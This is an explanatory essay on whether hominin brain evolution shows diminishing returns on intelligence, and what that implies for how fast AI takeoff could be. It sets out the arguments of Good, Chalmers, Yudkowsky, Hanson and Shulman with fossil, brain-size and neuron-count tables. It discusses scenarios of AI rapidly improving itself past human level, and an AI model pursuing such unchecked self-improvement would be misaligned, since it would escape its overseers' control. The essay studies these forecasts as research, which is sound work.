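# What human evolution suggests about AI takeoff: do gains in intelligence get harder near human level?

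## The question, and the evolutionary facts it rests on

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasts of how long it would last differ widely, and much of the difference comes from disagreement about how hard it will be to improve machines that are already about as able as people. The next improvement might take more work than the last one, the same amount, or less. Before AI, evolution was the only process that had raised intelligence from the level of an ape to the level of a person. Writers who expect a fast takeoff and writers who expect a slow one both use it as evidence.

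### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of a very fast takeoff is more than sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that its successors could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and expected it to be built by 2000.

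The philosopher David Chalmers later set the argument out step by step in *The Singularity* (2010). He found that it depends above all on the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he named the proportionality thesis. This could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not much better designers. It could also fail gradually. In Chalmers's example, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above where it started. If every generation gained the full 10%, the tenth would be about 2.6 times as intelligent as the original, and growth would continue.

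So even if each machine can build a better one, the speed of the process depends on how much better each successor is and how much work it takes to build.

### Returns on cognitive investment

This quantity is usually called returns on cognitive investment, the ability gained from a given amount of effort, hardware or selection used to improve a mind. Marginal returns are the gain from the next unit of effort. The table uses invented figures on an arbitrary scale of ability.

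| Unit of effort | Gain with diminishing returns | Gain with constant returns | Gain with accelerating returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Third | 2.5 | 10 | 40 |
| Fourth | 1.25 | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 18.75 | 40 | 150 |

A difficulty curve plots the level reached against the total effort spent. With the diminishing returns in the table, the level never gets past 20. Other kinds of diminishing returns have no ceiling. For instance, if ability grows with the square root of total effort, a hundred times the effort produces ten times the ability, and ability can keep growing without limit.

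In Good's scenario the machines also supply the effort, so they supply it faster as they improve. As a simplification, suppose that ability *I* depends on total effort *E*, and that machines supply effort at a rate equal to their ability, so that d*E*/d*t* = *I*. With constant returns (*I* = *E*), ability grows exponentially. With *I* = √*E*, ability rises by the same amount every year, so there is no explosion. With *I* = *E*², ability would mathematically become infinite at a finite date; in practice it would rise until it reached some physical limit. Fairly small differences in the difficulty curve thus lead to very different takeoffs.

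A claim about returns also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers points out that if the argument works for one measure, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. The answer means little unless the measure tracks something people would recognise as intelligence.

### The factor k and three scenarios

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) turned Good's thesis into an explicit question about returns. He starts with the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. The pile of uranium and graphite had a multiplication factor *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. A reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

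The Chicago pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both how much each round yields and how soon the next round starts.

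For minds, *k* is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces. Yudkowsky starts with the nuclear pile because it is a simple process, and says he is not arguing by analogy. He then describes three possible futures.

If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The reasoning is that many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that puts work *w* into improving itself would gain only about log(*w*), and reinvesting that gain would add very little. Engineers might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would get only logarithmically more done than one, and hiring people would be cheaper.

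If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as people reinvested what they discovered and earned. AI systems would join them as additional workers, and growth would speed up gradually as AI took over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted an economy that doubles in between a month and a year. That is extremely fast by historical standards, though it might leave people some time to react.

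An "intelligence explosion" proper, also called a hard takeoff, needs a *k* well above 1 and short delays between rounds. In this scenario, an AI improves by rewriting its own software or getting hold of more of the computers that already exist, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky thinks this is likely, partly because he sees no sign in the record of human evolution that gains in intelligence were getting harder. The general idea is still current. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

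### From the split with chimpanzees to *Homo sapiens*

Hominins are all the species on the human side of the split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) dates that split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, while *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* (2024) uses a figure of about 7 million.

Brains almost never fossilise, so researchers measure endocranial volume, the volume of the braincase. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists the average for each species. Chimpanzees today average 405 ml. The oldest skull attributed to a hominin, *Sahelanthropus* from Chad, is about 7 million years old and held 360 to 370 ml, so the human line began with brains no larger than an ape's. The table gives the main later stages.

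| Hominin | Approximate date | Mean volume | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 to 1.5 million years ago | 609 ml | 6 |
| Early African *Homo erectus* (also called *Homo ergaster*) | 2 to 1.5 million years ago | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* in Java and China | 1.3 million to 110,000 years ago | 959 ml | 15 |
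| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 years ago | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 (perhaps earlier) to 40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | Upper Palaeolithic | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, modern | Recent | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

Brain volume increased about fourfold in seven million years, with most of the increase in the last two million. Researchers dispute whether the pace was steady, stepwise or accelerating. The species in the table don't form a single line of descent. Several lived at the same time, and Neanderthals were close relatives of modern humans, with some interbreeding, rather than an earlier stage in their evolution.

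The dates for a species can change with new finds, and researchers disagree about which fossils belong to it. A skull fragment from Drimolen cave in South Africa supports the presence of *Homo erectus* there 2 million years ago, about 200,000 years earlier than the traditional date, according to Ancient Herald's *Adult Homo erectus fossil from Drimolen dated to 2 million years* (2026). The Natural History Museum's *Homo erectus our ancient ancestor* gives the species a brain size of 550 to 1,250 ml, while *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* gives 900 to 1,150 ml for all but the earliest populations. Much of the difference comes from small early skulls, such as those from Dmanisi in Georgia, which many researchers count as *Homo erectus* but Tattersall and colleagues leave out. Live Science's *Homo erectus* dates *Homo sapiens* to 300,000 years ago,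 while Tattersall and colleagues start the species at about 230,000 because they do not count the older skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco.

Braincase volume is a rough guide even to brain size. *From fossils to mind* notes that an adult's braincase also holds fluid, membranes and blood vessels. Different methods can also give different volumes for the same skull. One skull from Java measured 870 ml by water displacement and 959 ml by digital scan. Body size is usually unknown for fossil skulls, so it is hard to tell how much of an increase in brain size was encephalization, or growth relative to the body.

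Brain volume is an even rougher guide to intelligence. *Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, had a braincase of only about 430 ml. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* points out that it nevertheless made sophisticated tools.

### How natural selection works

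In biology, fitness is an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Members of a species differ, and some of these differences are heritable, meaning they pass from parent to child. When a heritable difference affects fitness, the version with higher fitness becomes more common over the generations. A difference that isn't heritable can't spread this way. If some hominins had had larger brains only because they ate better as children, their own children would not have inherited the advantage.

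Selection pressure is how strongly a trait is linked to fitness, and it varies between species and over time. In Yudkowsky's example, a better brain is much more likely than better armour plating to decide a contest between two humans, while armour matters more for scorpions. The energy a trait uses also matters. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so a larger one raises fitness only if the added ability benefits its owner more than using the same energy elsewhere would, such as on the immune system.

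Biologists express the advantage of a gene variant as a selection coefficient, *s*. A new variant with *s* = 0.03 makes its bearer 3% fitter than average. Its chance of spreading to the whole population is only about 2*s*, or 6%, because most new variants disappear by chance while they are still rare. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the size of the population. For a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations, or roughly 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. A variant with a tenth of the advantage has a tenth of the chance of spreading and takes ten times as long.

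Cumulative selection, the selection pressure added up over generations, is evolution's counterpart to the total effort on a difficulty curve. The fossil record provides dates, but these don't measure cumulative selection, because a million years of strong selection on brains contains far more effort than a million years of weak selection.

### The links between selection and power

An argument from human evolution to AI depends on several steps that are easy to confuse. Selection changes the design of brains, which changes what an individual can do. Individual ability then affects both the individual's fitness and the power of the group. Each dispute about the evolutionary evidence concerns one of these steps.

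The strength of selection on hominin brains corresponds to the effort that went into improving their design. If selection was weak and the design changed a lot, improvement took little effort. If selection became far stronger at some point, or only then began to favour the abilities that make humans powerful, a sudden rise in intelligence may reflect more effort rather than an easier problem. In AI, developers take the place of selection, and whether they need similar effort to make improvements is a separate question.

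A brain's design includes its size, wiring and timetable of growth, but fossils mainly preserve evidence of size. Among living people, brain size correlates with measured IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition may account for part of that. Researchers disagree about whether human ability required new mental mechanisms or just a larger primate brain with a longer period of learning.

Greater ability also does not always bring greater fitness. Von Neumann, whom Yudkowsky uses to represent the top of the human range, had one child. Brains grow over evolutionary time when the extra ability leads to enough additional offspring to outweigh the drawbacks of a larger brain. Yudkowsky therefore treats the growth of hominin brains as evidence about fitness returns, not as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with brain size. When brains stop growing, it may be because larger brains no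 longer add much ability or because more ability no longer adds offspring. Only the first would suggest that intelligence itself was getting harder to improve.

Collective power is the most visible difference between humans and chimpanzees, and the hardest to trace to individual brains. Humans went to the Moon, but they also far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. Language and writing allow cumulative culture, in which people pass on and improve knowledge until no individual could have invented it alone. Yudkowsky grants that any share of human achievement credited to population or writing can't also be credited to better brains. Some of the advantage may also be a one-time gain from crossing a threshold such as language. The dispute about culture centers on how much of the human lead came from such a gain.

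## The argument that evolution shows no diminishing returns

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* makes the fullest case for a fast takeoff based on human evolution. Natural selection is a crude way to design anything, because it depends on random mutations and has no foresight. It also worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of mammals, with no new development on the scale of sexual reproduction to make it more effective. Hominins still became far more intelligent, and Yudkowsky finds no sign that each improvement took much longer than the one before. He argues that if a blind process working at a steady rate could do this, researchers who become more intelligent as they work should speed up.

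He argues against the idea that each equal step in ability takes exponentially more effort, for instance ten times as much as the step before. His evidence is the dates of the fossils, the growth of the brain, and the lack of any living species close to humans in intelligence.

### The time between fossils

Yudkowsky puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. The second step would have taken 32 million years if it had been ten times as hard as the first and selection had worked at the same rate throughout.

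These dates are rough. The intervals add up to five million years and seem to run to the present day, not to the origin of *Homo sapiens*. If *Australopithecus afarensis* appeared 3.9 million years ago, *Homo erectus* 2 million and *Homo sapiens* 300,000, the intervals between them are 1.9 and 1.7 million years, which is still far from a ratio of ten.

The choice of fossils is harder to defend. The comparison works only if the two steps were about equally large gains in intelligence, and nobody has measured whether they were. Yudkowsky raises this problem himself, imagining a reader who complains that he has picked three named markers that happen not to be spaced ten to one. His answer, which he describes as waving his hands, is that throat shapes (which matter for speech), stone tools and campfires "just sort of look linear" over time, or somewhat better than linear, and that a chart of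 brain size looks the same.

Brain volumes offer a partial check. In the averages that Tattersall and colleagues list, the first step added 379 ml (from 446 to 825) and the second added 674 ml (to 1,499 in late Ice Age people). The second step was much larger in millilitres but about the same as a percentage (82%, compared with 85% for the first). Growth therefore didn't slow by either measure, but it sped up only in millilitres. The pattern also depends on which markers are compared. Brains grew by only about 80 ml in the three million years from *Sahelanthropus* to *Australopithecus afarensis*, so a comparison that starts there shows growth taking off later. A comparison of late Ice Age people with people today shows brains shrinking.

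The starting point for counting effort also matters. Hanson dates the first animal brains to about 600 million years ago. Suppose selection on brains had been steady ever since, and ability grew with the logarithm of total selection. The last five million years are such a small part of 600 million that the curve would be almost straight over them. The gain per million years would have been only about 0.4% lower in Yudkowsky's second interval than in his first. Comparing two recent intervals therefore can't detect diminishing returns of this kind.

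The size of the hominin gain counts against such a curve. On that curve, the last five million years would have supplied only about 1% of the ability gained in the last 300 million, and the gap between apes and people looks much bigger than that. This argument is different from the one about intervals, and it fails if selection on hominin brains was unusually strong or if much of the gap is due to culture.

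### Why brains grew instead of shrinking

The argument from brain size depends on the competition for energy between the brain and the rest of the body, rather than treating the fourfold increase itself as evidence of large returns. Over time, selection shifts energy between them until the last unit adds about the same fitness in either one.

Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. Yudkowsky points out that this could lead to smaller brains. A person whose rooms are already bright enough will respond to more efficient light bulbs by spending less on lighting. Similarly, if hominins only needed to outwit deer and were already clever enough to do so, a more efficient brain would evolve into a smaller one.

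Brains could also shrink if some part of them scaled badly. Yudkowsky's example is a meal made of a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of work. The first hot dog also takes one unit, but the second takes two, the third three, and so on. Nine meals then take 54 units, 45 for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns. Even if the buns become free, 54 units aren't enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs alone take 55.

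Yudkowsky concludes from the growth of hominin brains that better "algorithms", meaning better ways of processing information, made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which using something more efficiently raises the total amount people spend on it. For example, if efficient lighting makes extra light worth buying, the lighting bill can go up. If Yudkowsky is right, neither the fitness gained from extra thinking nor the thinking gained from extra tissue can have been falling off sharply.

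This inference holds only if the algorithms did improve. Yudkowsky believes they did because organs can change size quickly under strong selection. If scaling up an *Australopithecus* brain four times were enough to make a human, he thinks evolution would have done it much sooner. He was a little more careful when he announced the paper, writing that brains became more valuable "presumably due to improved brain wiring algorithms".

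A larger brain can also become worthwhile without better wiring. A species that gets more food, for example, can support more brain tissue. DeLong, in *what is man that thou art mindful*, points to work by Herman Pontzer and colleagues on metabolism and human brain size, and connects the high-energy human way of life with food sharing and larger reserves of fat. Thinking might also have become more useful because hominins moved into new habitats or because their rivals became cleverer. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a newer statement of Yudkowsky's position on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts less weight on wiring than he did in 2013. It describes human brains as "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware". If the upgrade was slight, it explains less of the growth in brain size than a large one would.

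A simple model shows how far the growth of brains counts against diminishing returns. Let brain power *P* be the size of the brain multiplied by the efficiency of its design. Brain power increases fitness, but each unit of size uses a fixed amount of energy, which lowers fitness. Selection settles on the size that maximizes net fitness. In every row of the table, further increases in brain power add less and less fitness, but the rate of decline differs between rows.

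| Fitness benefit | Brain size if the design becomes four times as efficient | Brain size if energy becomes four times as cheap |
|---|---|---|
| √*P* | 4 times as large | 16 times as large |
| ln *P* | Unchanged | 4 times as large |
| 1 − 1/*P* | Half as large | Twice as large |

With a square-root benefit, a design four times as efficient leads to a brain four times as large, even though each extra unit of brain power adds less fitness than the last. So brain growth is compatible with moderately diminishing returns, but it counts against the steeper kinds in the two lower rows if better design was the cause. If brains grew because energy became easier to obtain, even logarithmic returns could produce a fourfold increase.

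This fits Yudkowsky's modest, purely qualitative conclusion from the brain-size record. Hominins went from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* with much less than a hundredfold increase in brain size, so at least one route to human intelligence did not require exponentially more hardware for each gain in ability. The record is clearest as evidence against the view that machines will require such increases.

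The record contains no comparable evidence about what a brain three times the human size could do. Difficult childbirth is enough to explain why such brains never evolved. Yudkowsky adds that humans were probably not very close to the limit childbirth sets on head size, since some people with unusually large heads were born without killing their mothers. He also notes that some people already have brains 25% larger than average, and that this alone doesn't make them superintelligent.

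The blog post *why do people think intelligence will be easy* uses the energy argument to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that evolution made people as intelligent as was worthwhile, given the calories a brain uses and the size of the birth canal, and stopped when returns diminished. But the same reasoning applies to any species with a stable brain size. For a mouse, too, the drawbacks of a slightly larger brain would outweigh the benefits, and nobody takes this as a sign that intelligence is hard to improve beyond the level of a mouse.

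Yudkowsky suspects that improvements in hardware and algorithms also led to further improvements in each other. A better algorithm is more useful in a larger brain, and extra brain tissue is more useful if it runs a better algorithm. He compares this to paying $1 million for an innovation that improves everything a company does by 1%, which is a terrible investment for a $10 million company and an excellent one for a $1 billion company. If the same holds for AI, a developer might trigger rapid self-improvement just by running an existing design on much more hardware. Yudkowsky sees almost no way to estimate how likely that is.

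### Why humans have no close rivals

To test his view, Yudkowsky asks how the world would look if returns on selection had diminished strongly. He would expect several species to be not far behind humans, because the leader would have spent most of its time on the slow steps that took the most selection, while the others went through the easier ones. For example, if full grammar took far more selection to evolve than protolanguage, a simpler system without complex grammar, then chimpanzees should have had time to evolve protolanguage while human ancestors were still evolving grammar. Chimpanzees have no protolanguage. Yudkowsky contrasts this with poison, which millions of species produce without any of them being so far ahead that it has taken over the whole "poison niche".

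However, humans had rivals until recently. About 100,000 years ago they shared the planet with other tool-making species, including *Homo floresiensis* and Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours. *Homo erectus* had survived in Java until not long before. Modern humans are the only ones left because the others died out or, in the case of Neanderthals, partly merged with them through interbreeding. These species were close relatives that had inherited most of their abilities from the same ancestors, so they don't show that distant competitors can catch up. But because they disappeared, the number of intelligent species alive today is poor evidence about diminishing returns.

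The comparison with poison has a related weakness. A venomous snake in Australia doesn't stop a frog in Brazil from evolving poison, but humans spread across nearly all the land on Earth and can hunt a competing species or take over its food.

Chimpanzees would have caught up only if selection had kept pushing them in the same direction. Yudkowsky notes elsewhere in the paper that hominins could pull ahead because their useful mutations could not spread into the chimpanzee gene pool. Diminishing returns would have reduced this lead without removing it. Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that selection was far stronger on hominin brains than on chimpanzee brains, and thinks it almost certain that selection on hominin brains increased to some extent. If it did, the absence of rivals adds little to his case.

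### Folding the curve in on itself

None of this would imply a fast takeoff if AI improved the way hominins did, under roughly constant outside pressure. But an AI that can do AI research supplies some of the effort itself, which Yudkowsky calls "folding in" the difficulty curve. The problem is as hard as before, but how fast the AI improves now depends on how capable it already is.

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with Moore's law, the trend by which computer chips doubled in power about every 18 months. Suppose all the chip designers were programs running on the latest chips, and each doubling took them as much thinking as it took human designers. The first doubling would take 18 months. The designers would then think twice as fast, so the next would take nine months, the one after that four and a half, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky doesn't expect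 events to follow this path, because he thinks better algorithms will matter more than faster chips. He uses the example because fast minds are easier to picture than clever ones.

The same reasoning applies to ability in general. Let *W* be the cumulative effort spent on improving a mind, and let the mind's ability be *I* = *W*^*b*, so that returns diminish if *b* is below 1 and accelerate if it is above 1. In the earlier simple model, machines supply this effort at a rate equal to their own ability, whereas under outside selection *W* rises at a steady rate. The formula for *I* is only an illustration, since no one has fitted it to the evolutionary record.

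As before, a self-improving mind's ability grows linearly if *b* is 0.5 and exponentially if *b* is 1. If *b* is above 1 and *W* starts at 1, ability becomes infinite at time 1/(*b* − 1). The table shows the ability a mind reaches after nine units of time if it starts with an ability of 1. The first row uses logarithmic returns, in which each equal gain in ability requires multiplying total effort by a fixed factor.

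| Ability as a function of effort | Steady outside effort | Effort supplied by the mind itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + ln *W* | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| *W*^0.5 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| *W*^0.9 | 7.9 | About 320 |
| *W* | 10 | About 8,100 |
| *W*^1.1 | 12.6 | About 100 billion (infinite at time 10) |

If returns are logarithmic, letting the mind supply its own effort makes hardly any difference, and self-improvement is never dramatic. When *b* is near 1, the result is extremely sensitive to its exact value. Under steady outside effort, a *b* of 0.9 and a *b* of 1.1 lead to abilities of 7.9 and 12.6, which would be hard to tell apart in a fossil record. When the mind supplies its own effort, the same two values of *b* lead to abilities of 320 and 100 billion.

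The unit of time in this table is also unknown. It is the time the mind would need, at its starting ability, to match all the effort that went into making it. For a mind produced by hundreds of millions of years of selection, this might be a month if the mind is good at engineering, or a million years if it is bad at it. We can't tell which from the dates of fossils. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he predicts "bottleneck or breakthrough". If a mind can achieve a lot compared with its past development, it will speed up, and every gain will speed it up further. Otherwise it will stay more or less where it is unless someone else improves it. He expects few minds to remain between these two states for long.

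The mathematical infinity depends on each improvement taking effect at once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, and requires the time for each round of improvement to fall rapidly towards zero. Suppose that *b* is 2 but every round takes a year, as it might for a developer who has to wait for training runs or new chips. Once ability is high, each round roughly squares it, so that 100 becomes 10,000 and then 100 million. Ability is finite on every date, but it grows much faster than exponentially, so takeoff would still not be slow.

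Folding in also extends the curve beyond the evidence, because evolution got only as far as humans and an intelligence explosion would happen above the human level. Yudkowsky argues that we know of nothing that would make further gains sharply harder just past that level. He adds that the human mind has plenty of room for improvement, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads despite having a hundred billion neurons. This makes a barrier exactly at the human level look like a coincidence, but it doesn't establish what *b* is above that level, where it matters most.

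### Faster progress or stronger selection

So far the argument assumes that every million years represents the same amount of effort. Yudkowsky concedes that this is almost certainly wrong. As hominins used their brains for more things, success in competing with each other would have depended more on having a better brain. Selection on intelligence would then have grown stronger, which could explain some or all of any acceleration in the fossil record.

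Suppose that intelligence rose with the square of time. If selection was steady, effort rose in proportion to time and *b* in the model is 2. If selection strengthened in proportion to time, effort rose with the square of time and *b* is 1. If selection strengthened with the cube of time, effort rose with the fourth power and *b* is only 0.5. The same curve in the fossils is therefore consistent with an explosion, exponential growth or steady progress once a mind takes over its own improvement.

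Yudkowsky readily accepts the move from accelerating to constant returns. He expects intelligence to rise less steeply when plotted against cumulative selection than when plotted against time. In a 2008 blog post, he also describes a limit on how strong selection can become. When one trait determines which individuals breed, other traits can account for less of the difference in their reproductive success.

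He resists the further conclusion that returns diminish strongly, partly because mutations that bring too small an advantage rarely spread. He also thinks an enormous amount of selection should have produced an enormous result. In his view, people who believe that selection on hominin brains was thousands of times stronger than on earlier brains should also expect humans to be vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees, but some of his critics want to say the opposite.

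Yudkowsky grants one exception, which is sexual selection. If hominins competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a tiny advantage in intelligence could have brought a large advantage in offspring. Selection would then have continued to favour intelligence even when each improvement added very little to it. An AI working on a scientific problem gets no such disproportionate benefit from being slightly better than its competitors. Apart from this exception, Yudkowsky holds that finding diminishing returns in the chart of brain sizes takes "a baroque interpretation".

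That seems fair for the logarithmic returns he set out to refute, as long as individual humans really are much more intelligent than chimpanzees. It is less persuasive for mild diminishing returns. His argument about mutations sets a minimum for the fitness that each one adds, but a mutation can meet that minimum even as the gain in ability shrinks. A *b* of 0.8 or 0.9 would fit everything he cites. With *b* at 0.8, ability in the model grows with the fourth power of time, which is rapid at first but keeps slowing in percentage terms.

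### Hanson's objection

Hanson objects to the whole method. He and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on their blogs in late 2008, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson argued that anyone can invent a new abstraction to describe the distant future, and that most of them will be useless. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things", he wrote. He thought researchers should try out an idea on familiar cases, where they have plenty of data and rival theories to compare it with, before applying it to something remote.

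A curve relating cumulative selection to intelligence is a good example of what worries Hanson, because nobody has measured either quantity. When Yudkowsky said in the debate that natural selection had not met diminishing returns on brain size, Hanson asked whether this was an established finding or Yudkowsky's own. Hanson said that a new finding ought to be publishable, though a journal would want more analysis. Yudkowsky knew of no earlier work on the question. He answered that human brains are four times the size of chimpanzee brains, not a thousand times, and that most of the architecture looks the same. He added that selection on brain-related genes had been stronger in hominins, but not a thousand times stronger. Hanson replied that a factor of four was "far from sufficient" to show that returns had not diminished. The table of brain sizes above supports his reply, since brains can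 quadruple even when the benefit of added size diminishes.

Hanson prefers to extrapolate from growth rates that people have already estimated. He says growth suddenly became much faster four times, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and he expects the next jump to follow the same pattern. Yudkowsky has two main replies. The first is that everybody picks a different pattern to extrapolate. Ray Kurzweil, for example, picks Moore's law.

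The second draws on the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment in the United States, but it shifted when the Federal Reserve tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. A measured trend is reliable only while its causes stay the same. Human engineers produced Moore's law, for instance, and there is no reason for it to continue at the same pace if the engineers think a thousand times faster.

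Yudkowsky also asked how anyone could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast.

If AI changes the causes of growth, old trends may mislead, and forecasters need some theory of those causes. But that need doesn't make any particular theory true. In the same debate, Yudkowsky himself warned that history usually fits more than one abstraction. He also declined to predict the course of a takeoff mathematically, because feedback would magnify small bumps in the curve. Hanson has not changed his mind, and in *Vet Abstractions* he calls the use of untested abstractions his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

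More recent work has tried to answer the folding-in question with empirical evidence from AI research itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that feedback from automated research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

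## The argument that a larger primate brain and longer learning were enough

Yudkowsky credits most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms in the brain. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the foundation Open Philanthropy on AI, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that much of it came from humans having an unusually large but otherwise ordinary primate brain and spending an unusually long time learning. He thinks other animals kept smaller brains because the benefits of more intelligence would not have outweighed the drawbacks in their way of life, not because a better brain was hard to design.

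### Brain size and childhood as computing power

The computing power needed to train a neural network depends on the network's size and the amount of training. Shulman compares brain size to network size and childhood to training. The human brain is more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and human childhood is longer. If human childhood offered twice as much learning (a figure used only for illustration), a human brain would do about six times as much computing as a chimpanzee's while growing up. Humans also spend more of their attention on learning. They copy each other more than other primates do and keep playing as adults.

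Shulman calls this a "brute force story". He finds it plausible partly because AI models have improved consistently with more computing power. Larger models have done several things that sceptics had said neural networks could not do, such as working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

For most animals, a long childhood would do more harm than good, because they would probably die before using what they had learned. Suppose that a small mammal has a 50% chance of dying every three months. Half the young survive a childhood of three months, but only one in 1,024 survives a childhood of 30 months. Learning for ten times as long would have to make the survivors about 500 times as successful to make up for the extra deaths. A large animal that usually lives for decades loses very little from the same delay.

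AI developers face no such penalty, since training a model for twice as long costs only about twice as much. Shulman cites DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which estimated how much text a language model of a given size should learn from. By that standard, he says, a brain as large as ours should have many millions of years of education. The study's rule of thumb is about 20 words or parts of words for each adjustable number in the model. A rough calculation using that rule gives a similar answer to Shulman's. If each of the brain's roughly 10^14 connections counts as one adjustable number, and the brain takes in ten such items of text a second without sleeping, it needs about six million years. Shulman concludes that animals are severely undertrained for their brain size, although in 2023 he thought brains still learned more efficiently than AI models.

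### What made intelligence pay

Patel asked why other social animals had not become as intelligent as humans. Shulman answered that social animals do have larger brains on average, perhaps because they need to remember who has helped them and who is dangerous. In most species, however, further increases in brain size stopped helping long before the animals reached language or technology. Whales have large brains but no hands, so they have fewer ways to benefit from intelligence.

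Hominins ended up in what Shulman calls a "self-reinforcing niche". Language and tools gave each individual more to learn from others, which made a large brain and a long childhood more valuable. Better hunting, gathering and cooking then supplied the energy for still larger brains.

Yudkowsky had objected to explanations of this kind in a 2021 written discussion with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy. The parts of the human niche that reward thinking exist because hominins were already intelligent, so those parts can't explain how the process started. Shulman can point to hands, group living and fairly long lives, which hominins inherited from earlier primates. But the ancestors of chimpanzees inherited them too. These traits help explain why a primate took this path and a whale didn't, but not why only one branch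 of the apes did.

### The human brain as an enlarged primate brain

Shulman's main biological evidence comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts neurons by dissolving brains into a uniform liquid in which the cell nuclei float free. Researchers stain the nuclei and count them in small samples, then use a second stain that marks only neurons to find what share of the cells are neurons.

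These counts show that brain weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons. In a follow-up to the 2021 discussion between Shulman and Yudkowsky, Shulman cited her finding that brain weight rises with the number of neurons to the power of 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons would be about 40 times as heavy, and a primate brain about 13 times. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 g and a capybara's 76 g, but the monkey has more than three times as many neurons in its cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain most closely associated with thinking.

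The human brain follows the primate pattern but has an unusually large number of neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it weighs what a primate brain with that many neurons should weigh, and that its main parts have the usual proportions of neurons.

The table's figures are for the cortex and come from *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025). Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues calculated the predictions from brain weight, using a separate formula for each group of mammals.

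| Species | Brain weight | Cortical neurons predicted | Cortical neurons counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 24.5 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 8.2 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | 3.0 billion | 2.9 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.5 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 2.9 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Killer whale | 6,052 g | 4.7 billion | Not counted |

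Humans have between 2.3 and 2.7 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. That is a third fewer than the formula for other primates predicts, so humans fit the primate pattern only approximately. Still, there is no sign that humans evolved a special way of fitting more neurons into a brain.

The number of neurons also seems to predict ability better than the older measure, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas on the older measure, although gorillas are more capable.

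### Elephants and whales

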